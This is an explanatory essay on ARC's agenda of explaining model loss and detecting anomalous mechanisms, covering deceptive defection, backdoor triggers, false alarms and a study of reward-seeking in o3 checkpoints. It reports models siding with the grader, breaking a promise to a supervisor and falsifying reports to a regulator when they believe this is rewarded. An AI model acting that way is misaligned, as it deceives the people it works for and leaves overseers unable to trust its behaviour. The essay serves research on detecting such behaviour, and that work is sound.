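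The forum user VojtaKovarik objected to interpretability researchers scoring an explanation by the percentage of the loss it explains. Suppose a misaligned superintelligence, X, behaves exactly like a helpful assistant, A, except when it has a chance to take over the world. The explanation "X is behaving as A" would account for 100% of the loss even though X is deadly.

VojtaKovarik first claimed that the percentage of loss explained was a bad metric, but after some objections claimed only that it was not enough for guarantees. A commenter agreed, but added that researchers who explained 99.9% of the loss, and confirmed the explanation with something like causal scrubbing, would probably understand almost everything interesting that gradient descent had put into the model. The commenter admitted that the unexplained 0.1% could still be fatal, and that some of the model's machinery might come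 from something other than gradient descent, such as an attacker who planted a backdoor.

The missing 0.1% can be larger than it sounds. If a model's loss is 2 bits and the baseline loss is 10 bits, 0.1% of the difference is 0.008 bits. A behaviour that adds 10 bits to the loss when it occurs could occur on one input in 1,250 without exceeding that gap.

Researchers can also explain a high percentage of the loss while understanding little about the network. According to *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), statistics about runs of three or four words are enough to "explain" almost all of the difference in loss between one of Meta's large Llama language models and the same network with random weights. The exact share depends on the baseline. These statistics would reveal nothing about planning or deception. Most of what matters for safety would be in the remaining part of the loss, which is the hardest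 to explain.

### A model that decides on every input

The commenter's stronger argument was that a deceptively aligned model would probably do some processing about deception on a large fraction of inputs, so an explanation of its loss would have to cover that processing. Suppose a model computes on every input whether to defect, meaning to act against its developers. Its loss is 2 bits when it doesn't defect and 12 bits when it does. It never defects in training, so its expected loss is 2 bits.

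An estimator that found this decision but not what determines it might treat each answer as equally likely and predict a loss of 7 bits. To get within 10⁻⁴ bits of the true loss, it would have to put the defection rate below one in 100,000 training inputs. Even if the model never defects during training, its decision not to defect affects the loss on every input.

The argument doesn't cover a model that considers defecting only when it sees a rare trigger. An explanation of such a model's loss would only have to show that the trigger almost never appears. A planted backdoor could work like this, and so could a plan that the model doesn't act on until it sees a particular piece of news.

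An explanation of the loss might leave out a model's reasoning about whether to deceive, even if the model does that reasoning on every input. In a discussion of ARC's proposal, a commenter suggested that deceptive reasoning would be part of the normal explanation of a deceptive model's behaviour. Christiano replied that if the model always concludes "tell the truth" in training, one could replace that conclusion with a constant and get the same behaviour. A partial explanation could therefore include the constant without explaining how the model reached its conclusion.

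This is an advantage for anomaly detection. The explanation with the constant accounts for everything the model did in training, so it is plausibly good. If the model later lies, this explanation can't account for the lie, and the developers flag it. The method would work even if the model had occasionally lied in training, as long as it did so in a fraction of cases smaller than ε.

The constant gives very poor predictions of the loss on new inputs. An estimator that used it for the model that looks for signs of training would treat the model as always telling the truth, and would predict an error rate of 2% on the new distribution instead of 46%. Checking the estimate against the measured training loss wouldn't expose the mistake, because the constant gives exactly the right loss on the training distribution.

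ARC would need some other reason to reject the constant. Surprise accounting could provide one, because it penalizes an explanation for assuming, without a reason, that a decision comes out the same way a million times. The penalty would be much smaller for an explanation in which the model checks for signs of training and every training input contains them. Unlike the constant, that explanation also predicts what happens when the signs are missing. This approach to safety therefore depends on a stricter standard for explanations than accuracy, and ARC has only an informal version of that standard.

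### Models that aim to please the grader

Some models may have a motive that an explanation could not replace with a constant. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automatic one, scores what the model does. A reward-seeking model predicts what the grader will reward and does that. What the grader rewards is different for every task, so an explanation of the model's high scores would have to include how it predicts the grader's judgement. This would help researchers predict what the model will do when the grader rewards something the model's developers don't want.

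A reward-seeking model would make anomaly detection harder. If it has always done whatever would score well, then it cheats for the same reason when cheating would score well. Matolcsi raises the same problem for a power-seeking model, which behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later, and betrays its developers for the same reason.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether real models behave like this. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

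The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If both copies follow the grader, they will write code in opposite styles. The documents give users a different preference from the grader because a model that only learned what the grader likes might assume that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them.

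For each saved version of o3, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three coding-style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The models' behaviour changed much less when the conflict was between two other authorities. The trend towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

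The researchers then turned to honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
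|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. The 9% figure shows why measuring behaviour can mislead. Someone who tested the late version only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty would find it much more honest than the early version.

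To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat for reward. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The researchers also trained three models, each to please one authority. The method identified the right authority in most tests, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

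Later versions of o3 might have learned the documents better or had more room to recall them while reasoning. Højmark and colleagues examined several such alternatives and found that none adequately explained the trend. The results apply to versions without safety training and mainly to coding tasks. In the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the forum version of the study, one of the researchers expected that fake documents might stop working on more capable models because they would be better at noticing false information.

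A commenter there noted that the study analyses behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. So it doesn't show that an explanation of the weights would reveal reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment that comes closer to showing this. The researchers found activity inside Claude Fable 5 that represents the grader, and when they suppressed it, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the representation contributed to the high reward, so a complete explanation of that reward would have to include it. But the effects were mostly small. According to passages the commenter quoted, suppressing the representation mainly reduced habits of style and presentation, and caused no dramatic increase in misaligned behaviour.

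### False alarms

Anomaly detection can also flag too much. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the training cases, tampering and a clever defence against a thief would both be unusual reasons for the diamond to appear on camera, so the rule would flag both. ARC noticed this when it proposed the method. It also gave an example in which a billion equally common mechanisms keep objects in place and ε is one in a billion. Each mechanism is then rare enough to leave out, so the rule can flag an ordinary case.

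Matolcsi imagines an AI that protects the diamond from a robber's swarm of nanobots by shooting them down with its own. He doubts that any method would count this as the usual reason for the diamond's safety and still count tampering as unusual. His former colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases like this one, but he suspects that a slightly different type of drill could cause one. He adds that the disagreement may not even be meaningful until someone has an algorithm. Another critic pointed out that people often want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. If an AI invents the first cure for a cancer, the patient can't recover "for the normal reason", because no patient has recovered before.

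ARC's first answer was to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both sensors give the right readings because the diamond is there, whether nobody tried to steal it or the AI defended it. If a thief tampers with the sensors, their readings don't share that cause. The detector would therefore look for where the causes of the two readings meet, and flag a case only if they don't meet in the usual place.

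A later idea relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI tampers with two cameras and someone deletes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. Deleting half of an honest defence might let the thief take the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi calls this clever but has several doubts. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, and deleting part of its instructions to them might not make the cameras disagree. A thief might also tamper with the cameras, and if an honest AI had defended only half of them, they would disagree too. He also doesn't see what the idea has to do with explaining a network.

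Experiments with simpler detectors have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on the internal activity of language models to flag cases that differed substantially from those in training. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better ones. Their detectors didn't use the kind of explanations ARC wants, so the result provides little evidence about whether ARC's version could work.

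### What counts as the wrong reason

Mathematics has at least one clear case of a right answer for the wrong reason. If n is prime, then xⁿ − x is divisible by n for every whole number x, so you can test whether n is prime by checking a few values of x. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes this test for every x. Mathematicians can distinguish such numbers from primes with better tests. Christiano said that wherever he knew of two clearly distinct mechanisms for the same output, there was also an efficient way to tell them apart, and he asked for counterexamples.

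Winer admitted on ARC's behalf in June 2026 that nobody had turned the idea of a neural network having low loss "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined conjecture. He couldn't begin to describe how to detect it and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, though many of his colleagues remained optimistic. ARC now treats anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan and has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining low loss. Outside ARC, *MAD Agenda* proposes some concrete conjectures, and proving or refuting them would count as progress.

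For now, ARC's plan therefore relies mainly on predicting what a model will do. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that even perfect predictions would be enough, because alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, their intentions and the situation. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, you have to know why the manager asked, whether the manager was mistaken and how the result affected other people. The commenter argues that such questions can't be answered from any fact about the weights.

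The commenter accepts that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a model opened data it had no right to see or took an irreversible action without asking. The promise-breaking test and the chess case are similar, since anyone can check whether the model used the forbidden tool, and the rules of chess define a win. People supply the definition, and the estimator only has to predict how often the model meets it. The objection is much stronger against the idea that a complete explanation would also reveal what to predict.

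Christiano partly agrees. He told another commenter that computations and observable things are fairly easy to define, but that the diamond itself is much harder to refer to. He would define its presence as whatever causes the cameras and other sensors to show what they usually show, but calls this "far from a complete story". Winer sees the same difficulty in training an AI to serve its user. The AI should make the world better by the user's eventual judgement, without influencing the user to judge it more favourably, and developers would need a technical way to distinguish the two.
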